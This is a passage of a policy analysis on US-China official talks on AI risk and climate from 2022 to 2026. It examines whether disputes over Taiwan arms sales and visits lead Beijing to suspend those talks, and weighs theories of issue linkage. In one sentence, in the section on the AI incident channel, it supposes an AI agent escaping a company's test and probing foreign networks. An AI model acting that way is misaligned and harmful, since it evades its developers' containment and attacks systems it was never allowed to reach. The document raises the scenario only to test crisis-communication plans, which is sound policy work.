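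After January 2025 the reluctance was mainly American. Sullivan had urged Trump's incoming team to take up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and others openly mocked the idea of AI safety, which ended any prospect of talks. In April 2025 a paper from Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, reported that the administration had still not indicated whether it would continue the talks (Camp and Bachman 2025, *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

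Neither Sullivan nor Gewirtz, who both dealt with Beijing on this subject, gives Taiwan as a reason, and neither does Singer. The strongest evidence against Taiwan being a reason is the August 2024 meeting, where Wang complained about arms for Taiwan and agreed to another round of AI talks in the same two days. China had shown in July that it was willing to suspend talks because of arms sales and to say so publicly, but it made no such announcement about the AI talks.

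The phrase "at an appropriate time" left Beijing free to wait, and it may have decided to do so after the October arms sales. Nobody involved has said this, and the agreement in Lima makes it less likely. But it cannot be ruled out, because Beijing could have delayed without announcing it and China's internal discussions are secret.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, and Sun writes that both sides afterwards spoke of advancing cooperation on AI. But official talks on AI risk did not resume that year.

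### Washington leaves the climate channel

Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The withdrawal took legal effect a year later, but in practice the climate channel ended at once. Podesta left office with Biden, and Trump appointed no climate envoy to replace him. The State Department later closed the office that had handled climate negotiations. Liu kept his post but no longer had a counterpart in Washington, and the working group stopped meeting. When COP30 opened in Brazil in November 2025, the federal government sent no senior delegation.

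This was the second time a Trump administration had ended climate talks with China, and Taiwan was not a factor either time. The two American withdrawals did much more damage than the better-known suspension over Taiwan in August 2022, which halted formal talks for a little over three months. The first withdrawal lasted four years, and the second had lasted almost two by December 2026. Protecting the channel only from a Taiwan crisis would have left it exposed to the larger threat.

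The working group depended on both governments continuing to meet. The Sunnylands Statement also included commitments that one government could carry out alone, and some of these continued after the climate channel ended.

| Promise of November 2023 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| A 2035 target for the whole economy and all greenhouse gases | Biden filed one in December 2024: 61% to 66% below the 2005 level. Trump abandoned it | Filed one in November 2025: 7% to 10% below the peak |
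| Methane actions or targets for 2035 | Biden's target included a cut of at least 35% from 2005. Trump abandoned it | The main target covers methane, but Xi announced no separate figure for it |
| Faster building of renewable energy | In July 2025 Congress cut short the main tax credits for wind and solar | Aims for 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity by 2035, over six times the 2020 level |

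Xi announced the Chinese target by video to a UN climate summit on 24 September 2025. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". With this target, China kept its most important new promise from Sunnylands, to cover every greenhouse gas, eight months after the United States had abandoned the agreement.

China's emissions in 2025 were about 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, not counting forests and other land. If that is close to the peak, the promised cut of 7% to 10% comes to between 1.1 and 1.6 billion tonnes a year by 2035, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of what the United States emits. That is a large cut, but it is well short of what many analysts had hoped for, and some had called for about 30%.

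The baseline is also a weakness, because China has not said when its emissions will peak or at what level. A higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035. China would meet its target with a 10% cut from a peak of 16 billion tonnes to 14.4 billion, or from a peak of 17 billion to 15.3 billion.

It is also uncertain whether China's target covered all greenhouse gases because of its agreement with Kerry. Two weeks after the Sunnylands Statement, almost every government approved a text at COP28 in Dubai that encouraged this kind of target. Wang and Bland credit Kerry and Xie with carrying some of the statement's language into that text. If they are right, the bilateral channel mattered most by shaping a wider agreement that did not depend on continued US interest. China also had its own reasons to keep building solar panels and wind turbines, since it makes most of the world's supply.

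### December 2025

For most of 2025 there was little left to test Beijing with, because Washington had dropped both the AI talks and the climate talks, and the arms control talks had not resumed. Trump was also avoiding trouble over Taiwan for much of that time. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* reports that he blocked a stopover by Lai in the United States and halted arms sales to the island. Beijing did not reciprocate. On the day Trump claimed a deal over TikTok, it added six more American companies to its sanctions and export control lists, three of them for doing business with Taiwan's military.

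The pause in arms sales began to end in mid-November, when the administration approved about $330 million of aircraft parts. On 17 December it announced the package of about $11 billion, which included rocket launchers, howitzers and drones. The package was several times larger than the sales that had led China to refuse talks in 2024.

China responded on 26 December with sanctions on 20 American defence companies and 10 executives. According to Defense News' *China sanctions 20 US defense companies over arms sales to Taiwan* (2025), it froze any assets they held in China and barred Chinese organisations and individuals from dealing with them. The foreign ministry said anyone who sold arms to the island would "pay the price for the wrongdoing". Most of these companies sell few or no weapons in China, so the sanctions probably had little effect on them. Three days later the Chinese military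 began its exercise around the island.

There is no public sign that China also suspended any talks. It issued no list like the one of August 2022, and the Defense News report mentions only the sanctions and the ministry's protest. Officials may have quietly postponed some meetings, which would be hard to detect from outside.

By the time of the 2025 arms sale to Taiwan, China had no AI or climate talks with the US left to cut off. But the two militaries' maritime safety talks had continued into Trump's second term. In 2010, Beijing responded to an arms sale by cutting off military contacts for about a year. The 2025 sale was much bigger, yet Beijing apparently left the military talks alone.

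Trade is a more likely reason. Trump and Xi had agreed on a tariff truce at Busan only seven weeks before the package, and Trump was due to visit Beijing in the spring. Xi had more to lose from a general breakdown than at any time since Woodside. Sanctions on arms makers and two days of exercises let China show its anger without risking the visit.

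## 2026: AI talks resume while a Taiwan arms sale waits

### Beijing in May

Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May 2026 despite the December arms sale. It was the first of four meetings they expected to hold that year, and they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The governments had held no official talks on AI risk since the single round in Geneva two years earlier. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, confirmed the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said the "two leading AI powers" should promote the technology's development and improve its governance, but did not mention its dangers.

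During the visit, Xi also warned Trump that Taiwan was the "most important issue" between the two countries and that mishandling it could lead to conflict, according to a Kyodo News report in The Straits Times, *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the visit, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* pointed out. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford University's DigiChina, thought the promise of the new channels was uncertain.

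After the summit, Washington paused a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, according to *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Trump called the package a "negotiating chip". It includes Patriot missiles, an automated command system and a radar that scans in all directions, according to *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), an AFP report carried by eNCA. All three are for the T-Dome, the layered air defence system Taiwan is building. Taiwan had the money ready because its parliament passed a $25 billion defence spending bill in May.

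### A summer of waiting

Over the summer the two governments moved closer to setting a date for the AI talks, but Trump did not decide on the arms sale. He told reporters on 5 June, "We're looking at that," according to Taipei Times' *Washington still considering arms sale, Trump says* (2026). He also indicated that he planned to discuss the sale with Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, which would have given Beijing another reason to object. Rubio also said in June that the package was "under review".

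In July Reuters reported that the AI talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 4 August Michael McCaul, a senior Republican lawmaker, said that he expected Trump to send the arms package to Congress soon and that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales, according to Focus Taiwan's *Trump to send US$14 billion Taiwan arms package to Congress* (2026). Taiwan was still waiting for Trump's approval on 22 October, which makes it harder to believe that relations with Beijing would not affect arms sales.

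The next step was up to Trump, but reports differ on how far the package had got. McCaul spoke of Trump submitting it to Congress, while IANS's *Taiwan presses Trump on $14 billion arms deal* (2026) said in late September that Congress had already approved it. They may mean different stages, because congressional committees usually review a large sale informally before the administration formally notifies Congress.

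### The threat to cancel the summit

On 12 September Kyodo reported that China had told the United States it would cancel the Washington summit if the administration approved any new arms sales to Taiwan before then. The agency cited "multiple sources familiar with bilateral ties". The Chinese government had not officially announced Xi's trip, so it could have cancelled without publicly breaking a commitment.

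Kyodo's report is plausible but weaker evidence than the August 2022 announcement, which the Chinese foreign ministry published under its own name. China may have put the warning less bluntly than the sources did, and people who favoured or opposed the arms sale had reasons to talk to a reporter. One of Kyodo's sources also said China had "shown a cooperative stance" and was not hindering dialogue.

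If the report is right, Beijing used linkage differently than it had in 2022. After Pelosi's visit, China punished Washington for something that had already happened. In 2026 China set a condition in advance, when Washington could still meet it easily, since Trump only had to keep delaying a decision. China also used something Trump badly wanted as leverage. According to Kyodo, Trump was eager to show some diplomatic success before the congressional elections in November.

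Kyodo did not report any threat to the AI talks themselves. But the two governments planned to announce their AI agreements at the summit, so cancelling it would probably have at least delayed them. Trump approved no new arms sale, and Xi arrived on 23 September.

### Bessent takes the AI talks

The AI discussions began in New York the weekend before the summit, when US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). "We want a shared vision of common goals and common threats," he told reporters.

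Chinese state media were vaguer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive" and said they took place during consultations on trade and the economy. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the American proposal. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called this the two countries' first AI dialogue, although it was only the first under Trump.

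The new talks differed from the Geneva round in two ways that probably helped. Stanciuc reported that the two sides kept chip export controls, a sore point in 2024, out of the discussion. The officials already responsible for the trade negotiations also took charge of the AI talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that one of the American posts behind the Geneva talks, at the State Department, no longer existed after the change of president.

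Bessent was a more powerful sponsor than the officials who went to Geneva, and like He Lifeng, he had good reason to keep their other negotiations on track. But the AI talks might suffer if the trade talks failed. A Treasury secretary may also be the wrong person to discuss how a model behaves in testing, unless specialists handle most of that discussion.

### Two texts from one summit

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. The US published its fact sheet late the following night, and China published its text on 26 September. The table compares what the two governments published about AI, using the passages in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

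| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries had "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
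| Incident channel | Agreed to set one up for "SI incidents" | Agreed to set one up for "AI incidents" |

The texts are close enough that officials must have negotiated them together. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of "artificial intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the Chinese government used "AI" throughout, as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Either Xi had agreed to the term and his officials ignored it, or the White House exaggerated a polite response.

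The difference is probably harmless for now, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. But researchers usually reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. Under that narrower meaning, a fairly ordinary program that disrupted a power grid would not be an "SI incident", though the Chinese wording would still cover it. The two governments could settle this by writing a definition.

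The word "next" suggests that both governments counted the New York discussions as the first exchange. Only the American wording allowed a meeting in October, but under both versions the second exchange was due by the end of November.

### What the incident channel lacks

Berkowitz noted that some had compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison fits the channel's purpose better than it fits what the governments had agreed. Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz added that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other. In mid-November, shortly before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China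 AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

These gaps would matter as soon as a real incident occurred. If criminals used a Chinese company's model to break into American hospitals, Washington might consider that an incident and expect a warning, while Beijing might consider it an ordinary crime committed with a widely available tool. Bessent's original proposal covered only incidents that could affect national security, but the published texts don't repeat that limit, so they don't settle whether a case like this counts.

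Or suppose that an AI agent escapes from an American company's test and starts probing Chinese networks. The company would probably know first. It would have to tell someone in Washington, who would have to decide whether to alert Beijing. An official in Beijing would have to be on duty to receive the message. If Washington had no duty to answer questions after sending an alert, that official would learn that something had gone wrong but not whether it was still going on. The governments may have discussed all this privately. Publishing every detail would be unwise because an attacker could use it, but that doesn't justify keeping a basic definition secret.

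The published sentences also contain no promise to keep the channel open during a dispute over Taiwan. This matters because China refused a call after the 2023 balloon incident. The two governments did agree in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The White House also limited what the talks could lead to. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An incident channel fits these views because it lets each government warn the other without restricting what its companies build.

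### Taiwan in September, and the official reasons for delay

Trump said he and Xi discussed Taiwan at the summit but did not spend much time on it. IANS reported that Alexander Yui, Taiwan's representative in Washington, told CBS that neither government had mentioned Taiwan in its list of results. Yui took comfort from this and said the American position had not changed. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) listed Taiwan among the questions the summit left unresolved.

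The arms package was still on hold. But Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, said on 29 September that talks with the Americans were continuing and that he had received no notice of any change to existing sales. Ma Chun-wei of Tamkang University in Taiwan told the Associated Press that the US and China had more summits ahead that year and would put the Taiwan issue aside "temporarily". Ma thought further arms sales were still inevitable.

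American officials did not say publicly that they were waiting because of China. Rubio had called the package "under review", and other officials said in May that they were checking whether American stockpiles were large enough for operations in the war with Iran. In October eNCA quoted a US official saying the chances of splitting the package into smaller parts "have gone way up".

The stockpile explanation has some merit, because the United States may need Patriot missiles itself. But weapons can arrive long after Washington approves a sale. Taiwan was supposed to receive 66 F-16 fighters in 2024 and was still waiting for them in September 2026. Su Tzu-yun, a military analyst in Taipei, pointed out that production, delivery and training all take time. Washington could therefore have approved the package without giving up any missiles that month. A shortage is a better reason for late delivery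 than for withholding approval, though officials may not want to promise weapons when they don't know how soon they can replace their own.

Trump gave the simplest explanation for the delay when he called the package a negotiating chip, since he could use it as leverage only while the sale was undecided. His remark doesn't prove that China was the only reason, but it is hard to argue that China had nothing to do with it.

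### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the presidents' meeting at the third summit would "advance" the AI dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Testing was more concrete than anything in the September texts. It is also closer to preventing a disaster than an incident channel, which is useful only once something has gone wrong.

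Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Xi still met Trump as planned, for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..."

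Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account. Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This was a clearer statement about AI's dangers than Guo's in May. On Taiwan, Xi said the United States should "do the right thing" and avoid major disruptions to the relationship. By the same account, Trump replied that the United States did not support Taiwan's independence, which Biden had also told Xi in Bali.

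Xi also said that cooperation on counternarcotics and the repatriation of illegal immigrants had produced good results. China had suspended both as part of the eight countermeasures it announced after Pelosi's visit. It could therefore now suspend cooperation on more subjects than in 2023, including AI.

Bessent gave the American account on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved" in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck without human approval breaks the first rule but perhaps not the second, because destroying one truck may not count as a major action.

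Even the narrower rule would go further than the Lima agreement of 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of Shenzhen doesn't mention military decisions. Xi's phrase about human control is consistent with what Bessent described, but it could equally refer to a chatbot or a driverless car. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that over a week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. For now it is best to treat the understanding as something the presidents discussed and Bessent described, not as a rule that either army has adopted.

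The evidence for a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" is thinner. The phrase comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a secondhand account of Trump's interview with NBC. By that account, Trump said both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum safeguards, but admitted that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. According to the same report, the presidents agreed to maintain their trade truce, whereas Reuters reported that the truce's future still seemed to depend on their next meeting. Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI. He may well have used the phrase, but the interview as described shows only that the leaders favored having some safeguards, not that they agreed on specific ones.

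### Where things stood in early December

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue, with a date and a delegation, by 5 December. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count that discussion as the exchange. Specialists may have met without publicity, or the session may have been delayed, as the second Geneva round was.

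It would matter in practice which is true, because two presidents who spend an hour on trade, Iran, Taiwan and AI cannot compare methods for testing models. If the November exchange was the Shenzhen meeting, the work Bessent had described still needed a separate meeting.

There was no public sign that the incident channel was in operation. On 10 November Bessent was still describing it as something the two sides had agreed to establish. Since then, neither government appears to have named an office to run it or announced a test call.

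Trump had not approved the arms package by 22 October and seems not to have done so in the following six weeks, when there was no public sign of approval. A large sale would be difficult to hide, because the administration has to notify Congress and the Chinese foreign ministry would almost certainly protest. Officials could still have agreed privately to split the package or to postpone it until after the year's last summit, due in Miami in mid-December.

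### Restraint or insulation

The AI talks got through the year without a break over Taiwan, but this may be because Washington held back. Trump did not take the step that Beijing had reportedly said would stop the summit, so it remains unclear whether the two governments had insulated the talks from disputes over Taiwan.

Part of that explanation is documented. Washington paused the arms package after the May summit and had not approved it when Xi visited in September, and the two governments announced the AI dialogue during that visit. The Chinese threat has also been reported, but only through unnamed sources. The claim that the pause preserved the AI talks is an inference from this sequence of events.

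The chip restrictions of 16 November make the inference more convincing, because they show that Washington was willing to anger Beijing three days before a summit. It held back on Taiwan arms, where China had reportedly set a condition, but went ahead on chips, where no such condition had been reported. The summit and its discussion of AI also survived this serious dispute about AI. The new talks may therefore be somewhat protected from disputes over chips, but this is little evidence that they would survive one over Taiwan.

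Other facts fit the restraint explanation less well. Xi received Trump in May and agreed to talks on AI despite the record arms sale of December 2025. Xi also had other reasons to come to Washington, including tariff cuts and a trade truce that was due to expire, so he might have come even if Trump had approved the new package. China risked nothing by threatening to cancel the visit unless Trump ignored the threat, and he never tested it. Concern about stockpiles might also have delayed approval without any Chinese pressure.

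Trump does not appear to have approved the package after the elections, although he had less reason to wait by then if he had been holding back mainly to secure a summit before the vote. This is weak evidence that he had a longer-lasting motive, probably to protect the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027 and which both presidents wanted to preserve.

On balance, the AI talks went ahead in 2026 more because Washington held back the arms package than because the talks were insulated from tensions over Taiwan. Washington probably did not hold back for the sake of the AI talks, though. The summits and the trade truce mattered more to both presidents, and the AI talks benefited because they were part of the same diplomacy. Approving the package in mid-September would quite likely have delayed the AI talks. It is much less certain that approval would have ended them, since China had let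 formal climate talks resume within four months of suspending them.

Only an arms sale to Taiwan during working AI talks would really test whether the talks can survive one, and that had not happened by 5 December 2026. A summit was due in Miami and the truce was due to expire in January, so Trump had reasons to wait a little longer. If he then approves the package in parts, starting with a small sale of radars, China could let that sale pass, which would not show how it would respond to a sale of Patriot missiles.

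## Can a shared global problem be kept apart from Taiwan?

### Eight disputes in four years

Between August 2022 and early December 2026, the United States and China had at least eight disputes over Taiwan serious enough to put official talks at risk. China publicly suspended standing talks in two of them.

| Dispute | What China stopped | What it left open | Length of the break | What came before the return |
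|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022: Pelosi visits Taipei | Eight kinds of talks and cooperation, including climate | Trade talks, UN climate talks, some senior contacts | Climate: about 3 months. Defence policy: about 17. Counternarcotics: nearly 18. Theater commanders: 25 | Bali summit for climate; Woodside summit for the others |
| April 2023: Tsai meets McCarthy in California | No standing talks; left a US request for a presidents' call unanswered | Climate talks | None | – |
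| August 2023: Lai stops over in the United States | Nothing announced | Climate talks | None | – |
| May 2024: Lai takes office | Nothing announced | Climate and military contacts | None | – |
| June–July 2024: US arms sales | Arms control talks | Climate, AI and military contacts | Not resumed in 2025 | No return by then |
| October 2024: US arms sales of about $2 billion | One meeting of defence ministers | Climate talks, presidents' summit in Lima | A single refusal | – |
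| December 2025: US arms package of about $11 billion | Nothing announced | Military maritime talks, trade truce | None | – |
| May–December 2026: US holds back a $14 billion package | Nothing; reportedly threatened to cancel the September summit | Trade and AI talks | None | – |

The two governments had at least some climate contact during the first six disputes, and China suspended it only once. In 2024 China refused only talks about arms and defence. Since then it has not announced refusing any talks because of Taiwan.

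Six disputes with one suspension are a very small sample. If each dispute had the same independent chance of stopping the climate talks, the usual 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from under 1% to about 64%. But the disputes weren't independent, because Xi made each decision knowing how the last one had turned out.

The arms control suspension of July 2024 may not belong in the table. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Kulacki (2024) argues that arms sales were only one of Beijing's reasons. The Americans had wanted China to reveal more about its nuclear forces, and the Chinese had seen no sign that Washington would give up "strategic competition". The dates support Kulacki, because China had already declined follow-up meetings by March 2024, three months before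 the June arms sales (The Spokesman-Review, *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*). August 2022 is therefore the only clear case in which China closed standing talks because of Taiwan.

Few academic studies seem to cover the suspension of the climate talks. The journal article *Climate politics in global Hobbesian Jungle* mentions it briefly and attributes it to "a realistic evaluation on national interests", but gives no evidence of how Beijing made that evaluation. Shattuck's policy brief of August 2026 is more useful because it follows the countermeasures over four years, but it doesn't test rival explanations. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from officials, journalists and think tanks, many of whom wanted the talks to continue.

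### When linkage makes a bargain and when it makes a threat

The theory of linkage is much older than these disputes. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that governments in most well-known cases seemed to be using their strength on one issue to get their way on another. But they argued that linkage can also help both sides, as trade does, by making possible agreements that neither would accept separately.

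*Entangling Alliances* (Musgrave 2010) models a US president negotiating with a foreign government on two issues. Congress and the foreign government can each block any change. Policy on each issue falls on a scale from 0 to 1. The foreign government wants 0 on both issues, Congress wants 1 on both, and the president wants 0.5 on both. Current policy is 0.75 on the first issue and 0.25 on the second.

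Congress will block a move to 0.5 on the first issue because it wants policy closer to 1, and the foreign government will block a move to 0.5 on the second because it wants policy closer to 0. But if the president proposes both moves together, and each side cares equally about the two issues, each side's overall distance from what it wants falls from about 0.79 to 0.71, so both accept.

Climate and Taiwan are poorly suited to a package like this. Kerry had ruled out trading anything for climate cooperation, and US law requires the president to base arms sales on Taiwan's needs. China would be unlikely to accept an arms sale in exchange for a cut in US methane emissions. With so little to exchange, linkage is more likely to be a threat. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, distinguishes linkage based on coercion or threats from "mutual" linkage, which lets both sides escape an outcome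 they both dislike.

Threats to suspend something work best when the other side values it more. Suppose some talks are worth 10 to one government and 2 to another. If the second government suspends them, it loses 2 and the first loses 10, so the first should be willing to make concessions worth up to 10 to get them back. If the first government suspends them, it loses five times as much as the second, which has little reason to take the threat seriously.

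Even a well-aimed threat to suspend climate talks will fail if Washington values the talks less than its freedom to deal with Taiwan. This may be why China reopened the talks in November 2022 without any visible US concession. The suspension could still have discouraged another visit to Taiwan, and McCarthy did meet Tsai in California the next spring instead of flying to Taipei. But China had also fired missiles around Taiwan, which were probably a stronger deterrent than the loss of climate talks.

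Stein adds that a threat's credibility depends partly on whether a government can undo the threatened action. A kidnapper cannot revive a dead hostage, but Beijing can restart talks whenever it likes, so it can suspend them easily and its threats to do so are believable. Because the talks can resume, Washington also has a reason to wait instead of conceding.

Haas (1980), in *Why Collaborate?*, instead explains linkage by changes in what governments know and want. Once officials learn that methane from coal mines warms the planet, for example, they have reason to discuss mine safety and climate together. Haas refers to an existing distinction between substantive linkage, where the issues really affect each other, and tactical linkage, where a government ties them together for leverage. By that standard, Beijing's linkage in 2022 was tactical, since Pelosi's visit did not affect methane emissions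 from mines. When Chinese officials say that all cooperation depends on political trust, they are in effect arguing that the linkage is substantive.

Lohmann (1997), in *Linkage Politics*, also develops a respectable argument for punishing a broken promise on one subject by withdrawing cooperation on another, when countries deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose a government would gain 5 by breaking a promise and lose 3 in cooperation on the same subject, so it breaks the promise. If it would also lose 4 in cooperation on the climate, its total loss would be 7 and it would keep the promise. But if it would gain 9 by breaking the promise, it would do so anyway, and both countries would lose the climate cooperation as well. Lohmann also sets out conditions under which governments do better to separate domestic issues from international ones.

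Taiwan looks more like the case where the temptation is worth 9. The United States has sold arms to the island for decades despite Chinese protests, and members of Congress can visit even if the president objects. Linking climate talks to Taiwan is therefore more likely to damage the climate talks than to prevent the next dispute over the island.

### Four explanations for what Beijing stops

**China stops what the United States values most.** Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University told E&E News in August 2022 that China was looking for signals to the United States "that would actually sting". Shattuck similarly argues that China understood the cuts would hurt the United States more than China. If so, we should expect China to suspend the talks that American officials value most whenever it is angry enough about Taiwan.

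This fits August 2022 well, and it fits the reported threat to cancel a summit that Trump badly wanted. But the two stopovers of 2023 count against it, because China let the climate talks go ahead even though Kerry was eager for an agreement that year. In August 2024, six weeks after suspending the arms control talks, China agreed to another round of AI talks, which Washington also wanted. China also restored the climate talks first in 2022, although restoring them last would have kept more pressure on Kerry.

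**Beijing stops the cooperation that China values least.** This is hard to separate from the first explanation, because the best target for a threat is something the other side values and China doesn't. Trade is a useful test because both countries value it. China spared the trade talks in August 2022 and kept the trade truce in December 2025, which suggests that it weighs its own losses as well as American ones. The arms control talks also fit this explanation, because China had little to gain from discussing an arsenal that it was still expanding.

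However, in 2022 China cancelled naval safety meetings that protected its own sailors. And in April 2023 it left a barely active climate channel open, though it would have lost almost nothing by suspending it. Cancelling the 2026 summit would have been expensive, since the presidents expected to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods from each side, according to The Straits Times. China may have threatened to cancel anyway because it expected Trump to give way, in which case it would lose nothing.

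Zhang Jianyu, head of the BRI Green Development Institute, a Chinese environmental organisation, viewed the choice more favourably. In *Suspension of climate change dialogue seen as nation's understandable reaction* (Hou, 2022), Zhang says that including climate talks among the countermeasures showed that Beijing considered climate a cornerstone of cooperation. On that view, China gave up something it valued to show how seriously it took Taiwan. That is possible, but the working group had not met yet, so China wasn't giving up much.

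**Beijing reacts more strongly to a provocation when it is more visible and involves a more senior official.** A Speaker's arrival in Taipei drew a stronger reaction than a meeting in California or a vice-president's stopover, as this pattern would predict. Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in September 2026, notes that NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the collision between an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese jet in 2001 also led to major pullbacks from talks. Both incidents were very public but had nothing to do with Taiwan, so shielding talks from tensions over Taiwan would not protect them from every crisis.

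Pelosi's rank cannot fully explain Beijing's reaction to her visit. Gingrich was also Speaker when he visited Taiwan in 1997, and Shattuck points out that Beijing's reaction then was relatively muted. China has grown much more powerful since, which may explain the difference.

Arms sales fit this explanation worst. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that Washington approved $300 million of military electronics and support for Taiwan in December 2023 and another $75 million in February 2024. China was reopening its defence and counternarcotics talks that winter. In June 2024 Washington approved two more sales, worth $660 million together, and in July China suspended the arms control talks. Yet China announced no suspension after the record package of December 2025, which was at least 16 times as large as the June 2024 sales.

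The 2024 sales may have mattered because they came one after another and because Congress had also set aside $2 billion that April to help Taiwan buy weapons. The Chinese spokesperson did complain of repeated sales. But this doesn't explain the quiet response to the record package.

**Beijing does not always spare talks when a leaders' summit is near.** Summit timing explains its restraint in December 2025, when Xi was expecting Trump in the spring. It also fits the refusal to meet Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, in November 2024, days after Xi's last summit with Biden. But China suspended the climate talks in August 2022, when Pelosi landed in Taipei 104 days before Biden and Xi met in Bali. It left them alone in August 2023, when Lai returned from the United States 89 days before the two leaders met at Woodside. China could expect a summit in 2022 too, since Thom Woodroofe, a former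 climate diplomat, wrote in China Dialogue that August of a "slated" meeting in Bali.

May 2024 is another exception, because China didn't cut off any talks even though no summit was close. In September 2026, the summit was itself something Beijing could threaten to disrupt. The timing of summits better explains when talks resume, as they did after the Bali and Woodside summits.

The most plausible account combines these explanations. How Beijing reacts seems to depend on the kind of provocation and on how much it wants good relations at the time. What each side would lose then helps determine which talks Beijing stops, and both sides can use a summit to restart them. This account fits most of the table, but it has so many parts that it could fit almost any outcome. Another visit to Taiwan by a US House Speaker, this time during a trade truce, would be a much better test, because Beijing's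 desire for good relations would favour restraint while the visitor's rank would favour retaliation.

### What survives a suspension

Governments can keep a shared problem partly separate from Taiwan even when official talks stop. Kerry and Xie exchanged a few emails during the suspension, and China stayed in the UN negotiations. A UN conference is a particularly safe place for contact because China would have to walk out on almost every other country to avoid the Americans. Woodroofe predicted before COP27 that the conference would help for this reason, calling it "unfathomable" that the two largest emitters could be in the same room and one of them be unable to talk.

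Wang and Bland (2024), in *A Look Back at 30 Years of US-China Climate Cooperation*, emphasize local links more. California signed a climate agreement with China's economic planning agency in 2013, and Governor Newsom secured a new declaration when he met Xi ten years later. They think such links can "bypass high-level political gridlock". They also point to the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, where the two countries coordinated their pledges on the same day despite their other differences.

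Cooperation between states and provinces can't replace a commitment by the two national governments. California can cut its own emissions, but it can't set a national climate target, and a Chinese province that acted against Beijing's wishes would achieve little. The Sunnylands promise to include all greenhouse gases in national climate targets therefore had to come from the national governments.

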